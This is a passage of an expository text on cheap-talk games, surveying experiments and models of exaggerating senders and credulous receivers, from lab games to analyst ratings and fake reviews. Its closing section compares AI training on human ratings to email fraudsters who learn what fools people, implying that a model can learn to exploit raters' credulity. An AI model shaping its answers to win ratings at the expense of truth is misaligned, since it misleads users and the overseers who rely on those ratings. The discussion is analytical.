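| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
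| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the bias grew, senders revealed less and receivers relied on them less, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But once the bias exceeded 1, messages carried more information than in any equilibrium, and receivers followed them more closely than equilibrium predicts. Experimenters call this overcommunication. Receivers made poor use of the extra information. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions tracked the state no better than they would have in equilibrium (last column).

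With a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, so a receiver should choose 5 whatever he hears. Students played 580 rounds with this bias:

| Message | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Senders exaggerated heavily. More than half of all messages were 9, and a message of 5 came most often from a sender who had seen a state of 1. But the state was higher on average after a 9 than after a 1, so receivers were right to pay some attention to the messages. Cai and Wang calculate that the best replies, from the lowest message to the highest, were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6. Receivers chose actions that were too high, exceeding the state by an average of 0.64 over all rounds.

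This lowered receivers' earnings to an average of 66 points a round. They would have earned 72 by always choosing 5. A receiver who believed every message would have earned 58, and one who replied as well as possible to the actual senders would have earned 77. Senders earned 37, against 29 in equilibrium, so their lies benefited them and hurt the receivers.

Cai and Wang then sorted 32 students by level of reasoning, based on a session in which each student played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. They assigned a student to a level if at least 60% of the student's choices fitted it, and a receiver's choice still counted if it was off by one.

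| Type | As senders | As receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: tells the truth, or believes the message | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1: adds the bias, or subtracts it | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2: always says 9, or always chooses 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Best reply to how the others actually played | 4 | 9 |
| No clear type | 8 | 6 |

The two students who told the truth as senders were also two of the three who believed messages as receivers. They may have expected others to behave as they did. The third believer usually said 9 as a sender, and so exaggerated without expecting others to do the same.

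*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) reports the same pattern among students at the California Institute of Technology, who played with states from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, where theory again predicts babbling, the correlation was 0.34 between states and messages and 0.58 between messages and actions. Of the 17 senders whom Wang and colleagues tried to classify, one was at level 0, four at level 1 and three at level 2. Another four replied as well as possible to the actual receivers, four followed the equilibrium strategy, and one fitted no type. They did not classify the receivers. At a bias of 2, receivers earned an average of 80.6 points, almost exactly what they would have got by ignoring the sender.

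Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated this game with 118 students in Taiwan and found similar correlations of 0.39 and 0.50 at a bias of 2. They too classified only the senders, 14% as level 0, 39% as level 1 and 47% as level 2. Receivers earned 78.3 points, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 80.8.

The same students then played a simpler version with three states and a bias of 1, in which babbling is again the only equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang publish the full counts for this version. Senders said "3" in 1,105 of 1,542 rounds. The average state in those rounds was 2.09 and the average action was 2.03, so receivers as a group were almost exactly right. Of their responses, 18% took the message at face value and chose 3, 67% chose 2, and 15% chose 1, so the errors of trusting and suspicious receivers largely cancelled. Over all messages, actions were slightly too low.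 Receivers earned 75.9 points, but would have earned 80.8 by choosing 2 every time.

A positive correlation between messages and actions doesn't show that receivers are too trusting, though much of the literature treats overcommunication as a sign that they are. Senders in these games reveal some information, so a receiver who knew how they behaved would follow their messages to some extent. Receivers are fooled on average only if their actions exceed the average state behind the messages. This happened in Cai and Wang's game but not in the three-state game in Taiwan.

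### Do senders simply dislike lying?

The main rival explanation for overcommunication is that some people dislike lying. The economist Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people lie less when a lie costs the other person more. They also pass up some profitable lies, even though they would take an action with the same payoffs that involved no lying. If enough senders feel this way, messages will be informative and receivers will be right to rely on them, so this explanation does not require anyone to be naive or limited in reasoning.

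In Kartik's model, where lying costs are the only restraint on senders, receivers' errors average zero after every message. In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers' average action was too high after four of the five messages. A dislike of lying could explain how truthful the senders in the experiment were, but not why the receivers' actions were too high.

Most tests have concentrated on senders. Wang and colleagues recorded where ten senders looked on their screens and how wide their pupils were. When there was a bias, the senders' pupils widened by about 2% for each point by which the message departed from the truth. Because pupils widen with both emotion and mental effort, this could reflect guilt or the difficulty of deciding how far to exaggerate. Guilt should be stronger in senders who think about what the receiver loses. But with a bias of 2, the senders who looked more at the receiver's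 payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 points against 0.71 for the others. Senders also tended to look at the payoffs they needed for their estimated level of reasoning, which guilt alone would not predict. With so few senders, this evidence is only suggestive.

The Taiwanese students became less truthful in the simpler game, where Hsieh and Wang classified 63% of senders as level 2, up from 47% in the harder game. Twenty of the 59 senders moved to more strategic messages and six moved the other way. Hsieh and Wang take this to mean that senders expect more reasoning from receivers when the game is easier. A fixed dislike of lying doesn't obviously explain the shift, but practice could, because every student played the simpler game second, after 20 rounds of the harder one.

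Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In its main version, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two. The state was Blue or Green, and the sending team could say "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The receiving team then chose among three actions:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: sender, receiver | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
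| Green: sender, receiver | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

When the state is Blue, the sender and receiver both want X. When it is Green, the receiver wants Y, which is the sender's worst outcome. In the only equilibrium outcome, the messages convey nothing, and receivers choose the safe option Z and earn 50 points.

Before choosing, teammates wrote to each other about what the other team would do and what they themselves should do. The computer then carried out one teammate's choice at random, so each had a reason to argue for what he or she really thought best. These notes let Lafky and colleagues compare each choice with the player's own beliefs. They added two checks on motives:

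- Each student privately rolled two computerised dice and reported the lower number, for a payment that rose with the report. Nobody else gained or lost. Someone who dislikes lying as such should be honest here too.
- Students knew whether the current round would count towards the other side's pay. Someone who cared about the other side should behave differently when it did.

Honesty about the dice did little to predict honesty towards a receiver, and whether the round counted for the other side made no difference. Most senders chose the message that was best for them given what they expected receivers to do. When the state was Green, 53% said "either Blue or Green", which was true and also the most profitable message for a sender who expected to be taken literally, because a literal receiver would respond with Z. Overall, 80% of messages were true, mostly because telling the truth was in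 the sender's interest.

Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Their experiment gives good reason to think so for games like theirs, where senders in one state have no motive to lie. It doesn't rule out a dislike of lying in games where telling the truth lowers the sender's payoff. In Cai and Wang's game, two of the 32 students told the truth even though a sender who always did so would have earned 23 points, compared with 46 for adding the bias.

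### When taking messages literally pays

In Lafky and colleagues' experiment, receivers responded to the literal meaning of the message 59% of the time. This rate overstates their credulity, because most of the trust was justified. When senders said "Blue", the state was Blue in 75% of cases, so choosing X earned an average of 62.5 points and choosing Z only 50, and a fully strategic receiver would also have believed the message.

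The vague message, "Either", was the one senders used to deceive literal readers, although it was true. The state was Green 92% of the time when senders sent it, so a receiver who understood the senders would have chosen Y, for an average of about 74. Almost half of the receivers chose Z, which would have been right if the message had carried no information.

Given these frequencies, a receiver who took every message literally would have earned about 58 points a round, one who ignored every message 50, and one who knew how the senders behaved about 65. Receivers actually averaged 57.6. In Cai and Wang's game, by contrast, a literal receiver would have done far worse than one who ignored the messages. So whether credulity hurts the receiver depends on how often the sender's interests coincide with the receiver's.

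The same students then played a version of the game in which the sender announces what she is about to do, as in Crawford's D-Day example. The sender wanted to match the receiver's choice of H or T, and the receiver wanted to differ from hers, so their interests were completely opposed. Overcommunication disappeared. Senders played H about three quarters of the time whichever message they had sent, and receivers followed the literal meaning of the message about 47% of the time, no more often than chance. The students kept their roles from the first game, so the receivers who had taken messages literally there largely stopped doing so in the second. A model that treats each receiver as naive or strategic in every situation would not predict this change.

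Cai and Wang also tested whether receivers simply defer to someone who knows more. They ran a session in which the sender's information was correct only 90% of the time, and told the players so. Overcommunication persisted, which suggests that such deference plays little part.

### Are numbers to blame?

Most of these experiments make senders report a single number, which might create overcommunication artificially. Equilibrium messages are ranges, which are awkward to express as one number, so senders may just add something to the true number.

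*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports an experiment with 74 participants in Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. Some senders picked a number on a slider, and others wrote whatever they liked in a text box. Senders and receivers played first with a bias of 80, where the only equilibrium is babbling, and then with a bias of 40, where the sender can reveal whether the state is below −80.

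Free text made overcommunication stronger. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Receivers' actions missed the state by an average of 39.0 with text and 43.6 with numbers. The comparison rests on only three sessions for each kind of message, and Minozzi and Woon avoid a simple test of the difference because the same people played many rounds. But the result is contrary to what they expected, and it doesn't support the idea that number scales cause overcommunication.

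Their estimates can also be compared with the result of ignoring the messages. A receiver who always chose 0 would miss by about 50 on average. With a bias of 80, receivers who read numbers also missed by about 50, and those who read text missed by about 47, so receivers gained almost nothing from the messages when interests diverged that far. Senders did gain with a bias of 80, when text raised their average pay by about $1.16 a round and the receivers' by $0.14. (The payments were for one round drawn at random, out of a typical total of $21.) With a bias of 40, receivers missed by about 37 with numbers and 30 with text, both better than the 41 they would have averaged in the most informative equilibrium.

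Allowing vague messages doesn't remove the pattern either. In one of Cai and Wang's sessions, senders could send messages such as "1 or 3", and did so in 157 of 496 rounds. The correlations hardly changed. In Deversi's experiment, senders misled some receivers with vague ranges, and Lafky and colleagues' receivers who took "either" literally made the same kind of mistake. In a 2016 study of vague language, which Lafky and colleagues cite, Daniel Wood estimated both players' levels of reasoning and the share who are honest, and found that limited reasoning explained more than honesty did.

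### Experience in the laboratory

Repetition with strangers has had little effect on trust. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, the correlation between messages and actions was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Receivers' average earnings fell from 68 to 62 points, although they could have earned 72 by ignoring the sender. The students who believed messages literally showed no sign of stopping, though it lowered their earnings. Wang and colleagues found only very small changes over 45 rounds. In Taiwan, the correlation between messages and actions at a bias of 2 rose from 0.49 in the first ten rounds to 0.52 in the second ten.

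Receivers did learn in an experiment by Andreas Blume and co-authors, which Cai and Wang compare with their own. The game ran for 60 rounds, each player met the same six opponents about ten times, and after every round everyone saw a summary of how the other pairs had played. Senders revealed less over time, and receivers became less gullible. In Cai and Wang's game, a receiver saw only his own results, from a different sender each time, and one sender's message is little evidence of how senders behave in general. A summary of everyone's play gives a receiver the information he needs to work out how much to discount messages.

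Playing repeatedly with the same partner can also make senders more honest. In an earlier version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the same two players together throughout. A third of senders were at level 0, and the correlation between states and messages was about 0.5 even with a bias of 2. Senders who will meet the same receiver again have a reason to keep his trust, so in that setting trust is partly a sensible response to more honest messages.

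### Small and large investors

Stock-market investors have more experience than students and more at stake. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) studied how investors respond to analysts, who rate shares from "strong buy" to "strong sell" and tend to be too positive. They matched recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, used trade size to separate small investors from large ones, and checked whether buying or selling pressure was higher than usual after each recommendation.

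| Recommendation | Large trades | Small trades |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buying | Buying |
| Buy | No reaction | Buying |
| Hold | Selling | No reaction |

Small investors followed analysts' recommendations literally. Large investors read every recommendation as about one step worse than its wording, and discounted more heavily when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares. A mixture of naive and strategic receivers would produce this pattern. If analysts' reluctance to lie were the only thing limiting their exaggeration, all investors would apply the same discount.

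Unlike a laboratory experiment, the stock-market data do not include the true value the analyst had in mind, so they show that investors read the same message differently but do not measure anyone's error. Trade size is also an imperfect guide to who is trading, because an institution can split a large order into small ones. This would make small trades look more sophisticated than small investors are, so the real difference between small and large investors may be larger.

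Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider whether small investors are naive or just find it too expensive to learn about analysts' incentives. The models treat both kinds of investor alike, but the remedies may differ. Cheap, prominent disclosure would help investors who lack the information but might do nothing for those who don't think about motives.

Analysts' optimism might also be sincere. An analyst may choose to cover a company because she admires it, and her bank may win the company's business for the same reason. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), a later paper by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, tests this by comparing the same analyst's recommendations, which small investors mostly react to, with her earnings forecasts, which large investors pay more attention to. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both. An analyst who distorts strategically would give high recommendations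 but less optimistic earnings forecasts, because large investors are harder to fool and the company's managers prefer a forecast they can beat.

They found that this second pattern was common, and more so where analysts' incentives conflicted more with investors' interests. An analyst's past record on this measure also helped predict her later recommendations and forecasts. Blodget's private emails had shown that he didn't believe his own ratings, and this evidence suggests that other analysts didn't believe theirs either. These findings concern senders, and they indicate that many analysts expect small investors to take recommendations literally. The evidence that small investors do so comes from the 2007 study.

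### Bought reviews

Online shoppers read messages from senders whose motives are harder to see. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited paid reviewers through private Facebook groups. Ratings and review counts rose briefly while the sellers were buying reviews. He and her co-authors used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to estimate the effect on sales, which was large. When the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Apparently the products were worse than their ratings had suggested, and buyers were disappointed.

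Even so, the shoppers need not have been naive. A fully strategic shopper who can't tell a bought review from an honest one would discount all ratings a little, still prefer the higher-rated product and sometimes buy a bad one. To show naivety, researchers would have to find that shoppers discount ratings too little given how many are fake, which they can't do from sales figures alone.

An online experiment comes closer to measuring the harm. Akesson, Hahn, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Fake praise for the worst product led more people to choose it, and the estimated loss was about 12 cents for every dollar spent. People who distrusted reviews were less affected. A short educational message cut the loss by 44%. Education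 couldn't backfire as it can in the model of Kartik and his co-authors, because the experimenters wrote the reviews in advance and no seller could respond.

### How many receivers are naive?

Cai and Wang's data are the best for estimating the share of naive receivers because they include receivers' choices, the true states and a game in which believing the sender is a clear mistake. By their classification, 3 of 32 students, or 9%, believed the messages, but six others fitted no type. If those six behaved like believers half of the time and at random otherwise, the share is about 19%, and this assumption reproduces the observed correlations and earnings well. Cai and Wang also try a version closer to Crawford's model, with only believers, players who subtract the bias and strategic players. In this version the share of believers is about 30%, but it predicts far more communication than they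 observed.

A second estimate uses the size of the receivers' error. If every receiver with a bias of 4 had acted on the number he heard, the average action would have exceeded the average state by 2.2. The actual excess was 0.64, or 29% of that. A population in which 29% were naive and everyone else read the messages correctly would make the same average error. If the naive share were fixed, though, the calculation should give the same answer for every message, and it gives 21% after a message of 9, 24% after a 7 and 59% after a 5. After a 3, no naive share would fit, because the average state was higher than 3 and the average action was higher still.

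An upward error also doesn't require naive receivers. Cai and Wang fitted a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which players hold correct beliefs about one another but sometimes choose worse options, and do so less often the more they would lose by it. It predicts that receivers earn 66.3 points, close to the actual 65.7, and it matches the correlation between states and actions almost exactly. But it underpredicts the correlation between messages and actions, at 0.40 against an actual 0.53, and senders' earnings, at 24 points against an actual 37. Random mistakes can thus account for much of what receivers lose, but the model understates how far receivers trust senders and how much senders gain from this.

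In the Taiwanese three-state game, the share who took a "3" literally, 18%, was similar to the share in Cai and Wang's game. But the average receiver was not fooled, and the calculation based on errors would give no naive receivers. Some who chose 3 may have reasoned that a particular sender was honest. The studies of investors and shoppers establish that many people respond to inflated claims, but don't measure what proportion do.

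Roughly 10 to 30 percent of receivers are credulous when students play abstract games against strangers and the conflict of interest is large and plainly stated. The share falls when players' interests are directly opposed and probably rises when people have reason to trust. The range matters for the theory because inflation of b/α is three times as large when α is 10 percent as when it is 30 percent.

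## Whether credulous receivers persist

Laboratory experiments estimate the naive share at one point in time, but the models treat it as permanent. Kartik and colleagues open their paper with Edmund Burke's line "The credulity of dupes is as inexhaustible as the invention of knaves", and their model assumes this is true. Their equilibrium requires that no player could gain by changing strategy, except naive receivers, who could often gain a great deal by discounting what they hear. If naive receivers learn to do this, α falls and the analyst's exaggeration changes. Her lies keep deceiving people only if something stops them from learning or if learning isn't worth the effort.

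### When decoding costs effort

Suppose that decoding a message costs a receiver c, in the same units as his loss from a bad action. This cost covers finding out how biased the sender is and how many receivers she thinks are naive. The calculation below adds it to the model of Kartik and his co-authors and is not from their paper.

The sender inflates by b/α, as before. A naive receiver loses b²/α², while a strategic receiver acts on the true state and loses only c. Naive receivers therefore do better when

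b²/α² < c, or equivalently α > b/√c

With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.5. If 60% of receivers are naive, each of them loses 2.8, which is less than the decoding cost of 4. Some strategic receivers then stop decoding, so the naive share α rises, the sender exaggerates less, and naive receivers lose less. This continues until everyone is naive and loses 1. If only 40% are naive, each loses 6.25, so some of them learn to decode. The remaining naive receivers then lose even more, and this continues until none are left. A population that is exactly half naive is in equilibrium, but any disturbance moves it toward one of these two outcomes.

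Mixed populations are therefore unstable in this model. Universal credulity is stable if c exceeds b², since a lone decoder would give up c to avoid a loss of b². If c is less than b², credulity disappears regardless of its initial share.

Under these assumptions, only small lies last. When all receivers are naive, the sender overstates by just b. The sender overstates by 10 or 100 times b only when few receivers are naive, which is also when naive receivers have the most to gain from learning.

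A scale with a maximum limits how much a naive receiver can lose. In the hotel example, the reviewer has a bias of half a point on a ten-point scale. As naive readers become rare, she ends up giving nearly every hotel close to a 10, so a naive reader's loss levels off at about 33, the average of (10 − x)². A strategic reader still loses about 1.6, because he learns only which of three intervals the hotel is in. Decoding therefore reduces a reader's loss by at most about 32. If the effort of decoding, c, is greater than that, credulity does better at every share and spreads even from a single naive reader. If c is smaller, there is still a threshold share of naive readers, and mixed populations remain unstable. With c = 2, for instance, the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5, because decoding reduces the loss by 3.4 at a share of 0.25 and by 0.9 at 0.5.

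Readers also have an easier defence than decoding, which is to ignore the reviews and treat every hotel as a 5, for an average loss of 8.3. Readers who do this don't make things worse for believers, because a reviewer who addresses one reader at a time has no reason to adjust her score for someone she can't influence. How much she overstates therefore depends only on the naive share among those who respond to her scores. If every reader either believed her or ignored her, she would overstate by half a point, and the believers would lose only about 0.24. Credulity would then spread among the readers who had been ignoring her, because they would lose much less by believing her.

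### Populations in which the types coexist

In Crawford's D-Day game, by contrast, believers lose no more than anyone else once strategic players are common enough on both sides, so selection does not work against them.

A payoff penalty for strategic reasoning would help believers further in Crawford's game. With v = 1.4 and enough strategic senders, believers lose more than others only when they make up over 42% of receivers. Below that share, even a small penalty would make being strategic worse than believing, and the believers' share would grow back towards 42%, provided that they outnumber the inverters. A mixed population would then be stable, unlike the one in the share-tip model.

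In *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence*, Conlisk (2001) modelled a population whose members prey on one another, where the skill to do so is costly. He gave an example in which "tricksters" and "suckers" coexist in the long run. He also found that, in zero-sum games, raising the cost of a level of competence does not change the fraction of the population at that level.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a trickster takes 4 from any sucker she meets, and a detective takes 2 from any trickster he meets. Nothing changes hands in other meetings. Being a detective costs 2, and being a sucker costs nothing. The table gives the shares at which all three types do equally well, for two costs of being a trickster.

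| Cost of being a trickster | Suckers | Tricksters | Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If t is the share of tricksters, a sucker loses 4t on average and a detective loses 2 − 2t. These losses are equal only when t is one third, whatever it costs to be a trickster. A fine that doubled that cost would therefore leave the number of tricksters unchanged but double the number of suckers, because fewer detectives would be needed to hold the tricksters in check.

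The example needs at least three types. With only suckers and tricksters, a trickster's advantage over a sucker is the same whatever their shares, so one type would take over. If each type grew in proportion to its earnings, the shares would circle around the values in the table without settling on them. Games like Conlisk's also leave out the common interest that makes an analyst worth listening to.

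### Does selection favour smarter players?

Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, asked whether natural selection would produce the highly intelligent players that game theory assumes. His population contains "dumb" players, who always play the one strategy they inherit, and smart players at several levels. A smart player at the lowest level knows how the dumb players behave and avoids any strategy that could not be a best reply. At each higher level, players also anticipate the choices of those below them. Players who earn more have more descendants.

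Stahl shows that dumb players can survive alongside smart ones. If reasoning singles out one strategy in a game, the dumb players who inherited other strategies die out, but those who inherited that strategy do exactly as well as the smart players and survive. He also shows that if there is a limit to how smart players can be, dumb players never disappear, and that rising costs of smartness would impose such a limit.

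This is weaker evidence that credulous receivers survive than it may seem, because Stahl's surviving dumb players are right. Their counterpart in the share-tip model is an investor who habitually subtracts the correct amount without knowing why. An investor who believes every inflated report is more like a dumb player with a losing strategy, and Stahl proves that strategies which reasoning rules out disappear. Selection may not always remove such strategies, however. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which a strategy that is never a best reply to any population survives, even though other players choose the best reply to the previous period's population.

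Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studied players who reason a few steps. Level-0 players choose at random, and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else reasons fewer steps than he does. Each player keeps the same level in every game, and levels that earn higher payoffs become more common. Mohlin found that the outcome depends on the game.

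- If both players want to make the same choice, everyone above level 0 does equally well, so further reasoning has no advantage.
- In games such as Hawk-Dove, where it pays to do the opposite of what most people do, no population in which everyone has the same level is stable.
- In one of his examples, the stable outcome has 15 out of 19 players choosing at random. The players who reason all pick the same option and earn nothing against one another, while someone who chooses at random does better against them.
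- If the best strategy is always to be slightly craftier than the opponent, only the highest levels survive.

Mohlin calls games of the last kind Machiavellian. Exaggeration resembles them because a sender does best when she is one step ahead of her receiver, though receivers want to match the sender's level, not exceed it. The resemblance still suggests that credulity is least likely to persist in the kind of game this literature studies.

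Players at low levels of reasoning can survive even in a Machiavellian game if others can recognise them. Mohlin's example is the Travelers' Dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one. The player who named the lower amount also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. With amounts from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 1.5, a level-1 player names 4 against an opponent whose level he can't recognise. A more advanced player who recognises him names 3 and earns 4.5, leaving him with 1.5. Two equally advanced players who recognise each other undercut one another down to 0 and earn nothing, so the level-1 player does better against advanced players than they do against each other. In the long run, about 24% of players are at level 1, 13% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. Naive receivers of share tips also gain from being recognised, since the sender then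 exaggerates only by b.

In a later version, *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) found that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions, and extended the analysis to players who respond to the average of past play. His 2009 model leaves out the effort of thinking, and he notes that including it would strengthen the case for lower levels. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, reach a similar conclusion for the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the possible gains grow. Limited reasoning flourishes if players sometimes make reasoning mistakes and larger future gains tempt them to continue.

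Changing circumstances favour more sophisticated receivers. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012) argues that the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others is an adaptation to environments where new strategic situations keep arising. A receiver who has learned by habit to subtract 2 from one analyst's figures does not know how much to subtract from the next analyst's, but one who understands why analysts exaggerate can make a reasonable guess.

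These models show that selection doesn't automatically eliminate people who reason less. But none of them includes messages with a literal meaning, so they don't directly show that credulous receivers survive.

### Mostly honest surroundings

The communication researcher Timothy Levine has proposed a simpler reason why people keep believing what they hear. In his truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest without thinking about it, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this is a good habit because most of what people tell one another is true. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that he published with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster in 2010, about 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, and around 5% accounted for almost half of all the lies.

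People are also poor at spotting lies from the way others speak and behave. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If one everyday statement in twenty were a lie, a person who judged each statement this accurately would be right about 60% of the time, while a person who believed everything would be right 95% of the time.

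Honest surroundings also change the stability calculation. Suppose that only a fraction q of senders are biased, and that a strategic receiver must pay c for every message, because he has to investigate to find out which senders those are. A naive receiver now loses b²/α² only when he meets a biased sender, so credulity does better when

α > b√(q/c)

When b = 1, c = 4 and one sender in twenty is biased, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.11. Universal credulity is then stable if decoding lowers a receiver's payoff by more than 0.05. Being naive can therefore raise a receiver's lifetime payoff, even if it causes a large loss whenever the sender is biased.

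The calculation depends on biased senders being hard to identify. If a receiver can effortlessly tell who earns commissions, he can decode those senders' messages and go on trusting everyone else. Students in the laboratory experiments knew the sender's bias exactly, so any who believed her were making a mistake within the game. They may have brought the habit of trusting senders from settings where it works.

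We also need to explain why these surroundings are honest. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that signals can stay honest without being costly, even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. It gives examples in two standard biological models that earlier work had used to argue that honest signals must be costly. A sender who expects to suffer for lying may tell the truth, which costs her nothing.

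### Fixed responses in animals

A habit that benefits a receiver on average can look like credulity to an observer. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and females of their own species answer with a flash after a characteristic delay. Females of some species in the genus *Photuris* imitate the answer and eat the males that approach.

A male firefly that approaches a *Photuris* female makes a fatal mistake, but his rule may still be the best one available to him. Suppose he gains one mating if the flash is genuine and loses 10 future matings if he is eaten. If he can't tell her flash from that of a female of his own species, he does better on average by approaching as long as fewer than one answer in eleven is false. A fully strategic receiver with the same eyesight would do the same. Biologists can call this deception without supposing that the firefly believes anything.

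Unlike the firefly, a naive receiver in the models of lying could do better with the information he already has. He could work out a share's true value by subtracting the right amount from the price forecasts in front of him, but he doesn't. Someone who takes a salesman's praise of his own goods literally is making the same kind of mistake, whereas someone who believes a stranger's directions is like the firefly and can't do better with what he knows. Truth-default theory covers both cases, so evidence that people usually believe each other doesn't by itself show that they are naive in the models' sense.

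### Poor feedback and newcomers

To learn, a receiver must find out that a message was false, and this often happens late or not at all. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Levine and others, students recalled discovering lies mostly from what other people told them, physical evidence or confessions, and seldom from the liar's behaviour at the time.

Noise slows learning further. Suppose that an analyst overstates share values by $2 and that actual prices vary around the true value with a standard deviation of $10. An investor who keeps perfect records needs about 100 independent forecasts before the average overstatement is twice its standard error. If the analyst overstates by $10, the investor needs four. Again, receivers should stop believing larger lies first. Receivers who apply one average to several kinds of sender may not notice even large lies, because their errors about different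 senders cancel out on average.

Seeing more messages doesn't help a receiver who can never check them against the truth. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study fully rational receivers who hear an endless series of messages from a sender whose motives they don't know. The sender receives repeated private signals about whether a claim is true, each of them 75% accurate. An honest sender passes the signals on, and a malevolent one reports the opposite of each. If 75% of the messages support the claim, either the claim is true and the sender is honest, or the claim is false and the sender is reversing the signals. In that case, a receiver who began 90% sure that the sender was honest, and undecided about the claim, ends up 90% sure of the claim, however many more messages arrive.

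Cheng and Hsiaw use a model to explain why misinformation about vaccines or elections can persist among people who reason correctly. Letting receivers pay to check the facts doesn't make senders more truthful, because only some receivers check, though senders who care about their reputation may become more truthful. Since the receivers in this model aren't naive, lasting false beliefs are not enough to show credulity.

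Better feedback did make receivers in the laboratory less gullible. But even if every individual learns, newcomers can keep up the share of naive receivers. Suppose naive beginners replace 5% of investors every year, and half of the naive investors learn to discount analysts' reports each year. The share of naive investors then settles at just under 10%, or at 21% if only a fifth of them learn each year. These rates are invented, but the example shows that quite fast learning is compatible with the share of credulous receivers in the laboratory.

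A population like this is stable, unlike the mixed population in which receivers weigh whether decoding is worth the effort, because beginners keep arriving however badly earlier ones did. If learning speeds up as naive investors become rarer and lose more, their share settles at a lower level, but it can't fall below the 5% who have just arrived. Turnover is probably the best justification for holding α fixed, because the share of naive investors stays roughly the same even as the individuals change.

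### The case that people are vigilant

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five co-authors argued in their 2010 article *Epistemic Vigilance* that people are far from credulous. If receivers lost on average by listening, they would stop, and communication would end. Since it has lasted, receivers must have ways of protecting themselves. The article distinguishes vigilance towards the source (whether the speaker is competent and means well) from vigilance towards the content (whether a claim fits what the receiver already believes). By about the age of four, children prefer to learn from people who have been right before.

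Their account allows for a good deal of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but keep watching and react when someone behaves oddly. Levine's idea that people start from belief and turn suspicious when prompted is similar. The two accounts differ mainly on how readily suspicion arises and how well it works.

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising change far fewer minds than people assume, and work best when they tell their audience what it already believes. People also tend to give too little weight to advice. In experiments where people make an estimate and then see someone else's, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate.

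Mercier also notes that people who accept a wild rumour rarely act on it. Many Americans said they believed the 2016 story that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but only one man went there with a gun to free them. Such a belief does its holder almost no harm, so he has little reason to give it up. In the models, credulity means acting on the message, so surveys that measure only stated beliefs will overstate it.

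The argument from evolution is weaker when applied to a particular market. It shows that listening must benefit receivers on average, and the firefly's response does so even though some fireflies die from it. The argument is therefore compatible with a minority of senders regularly exploiting receivers, and with new situations in which the old cues are missing. An analyst's rating comes without a face or a tone of voice, and the investor may have to look up whether the analyst's bank does business with the company. This may help explain why small investors took such ratings literally.

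Senders can also seek out the people whose vigilance fails. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in 2012 why email fraudsters claim to be from Nigeria when so many people know the scam. His answer was that replying to each potential victim takes time, and a ridiculous story drives away people who would eventually see through it. Such a sender cares about the share of naive people among those who reply, which can be high even if almost everyone who reads the email deletes it.

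## Human raters as receivers when AI models are trained

Email fraudsters learn which stories work by seeing who replies. AI developers set up a similar process, for good reasons, when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

Engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why language models make confident false statements, describes three stages. Developers first train the model on good examples. They then show raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to build a reward model that predicts what raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score as highly as possible with the reward model.

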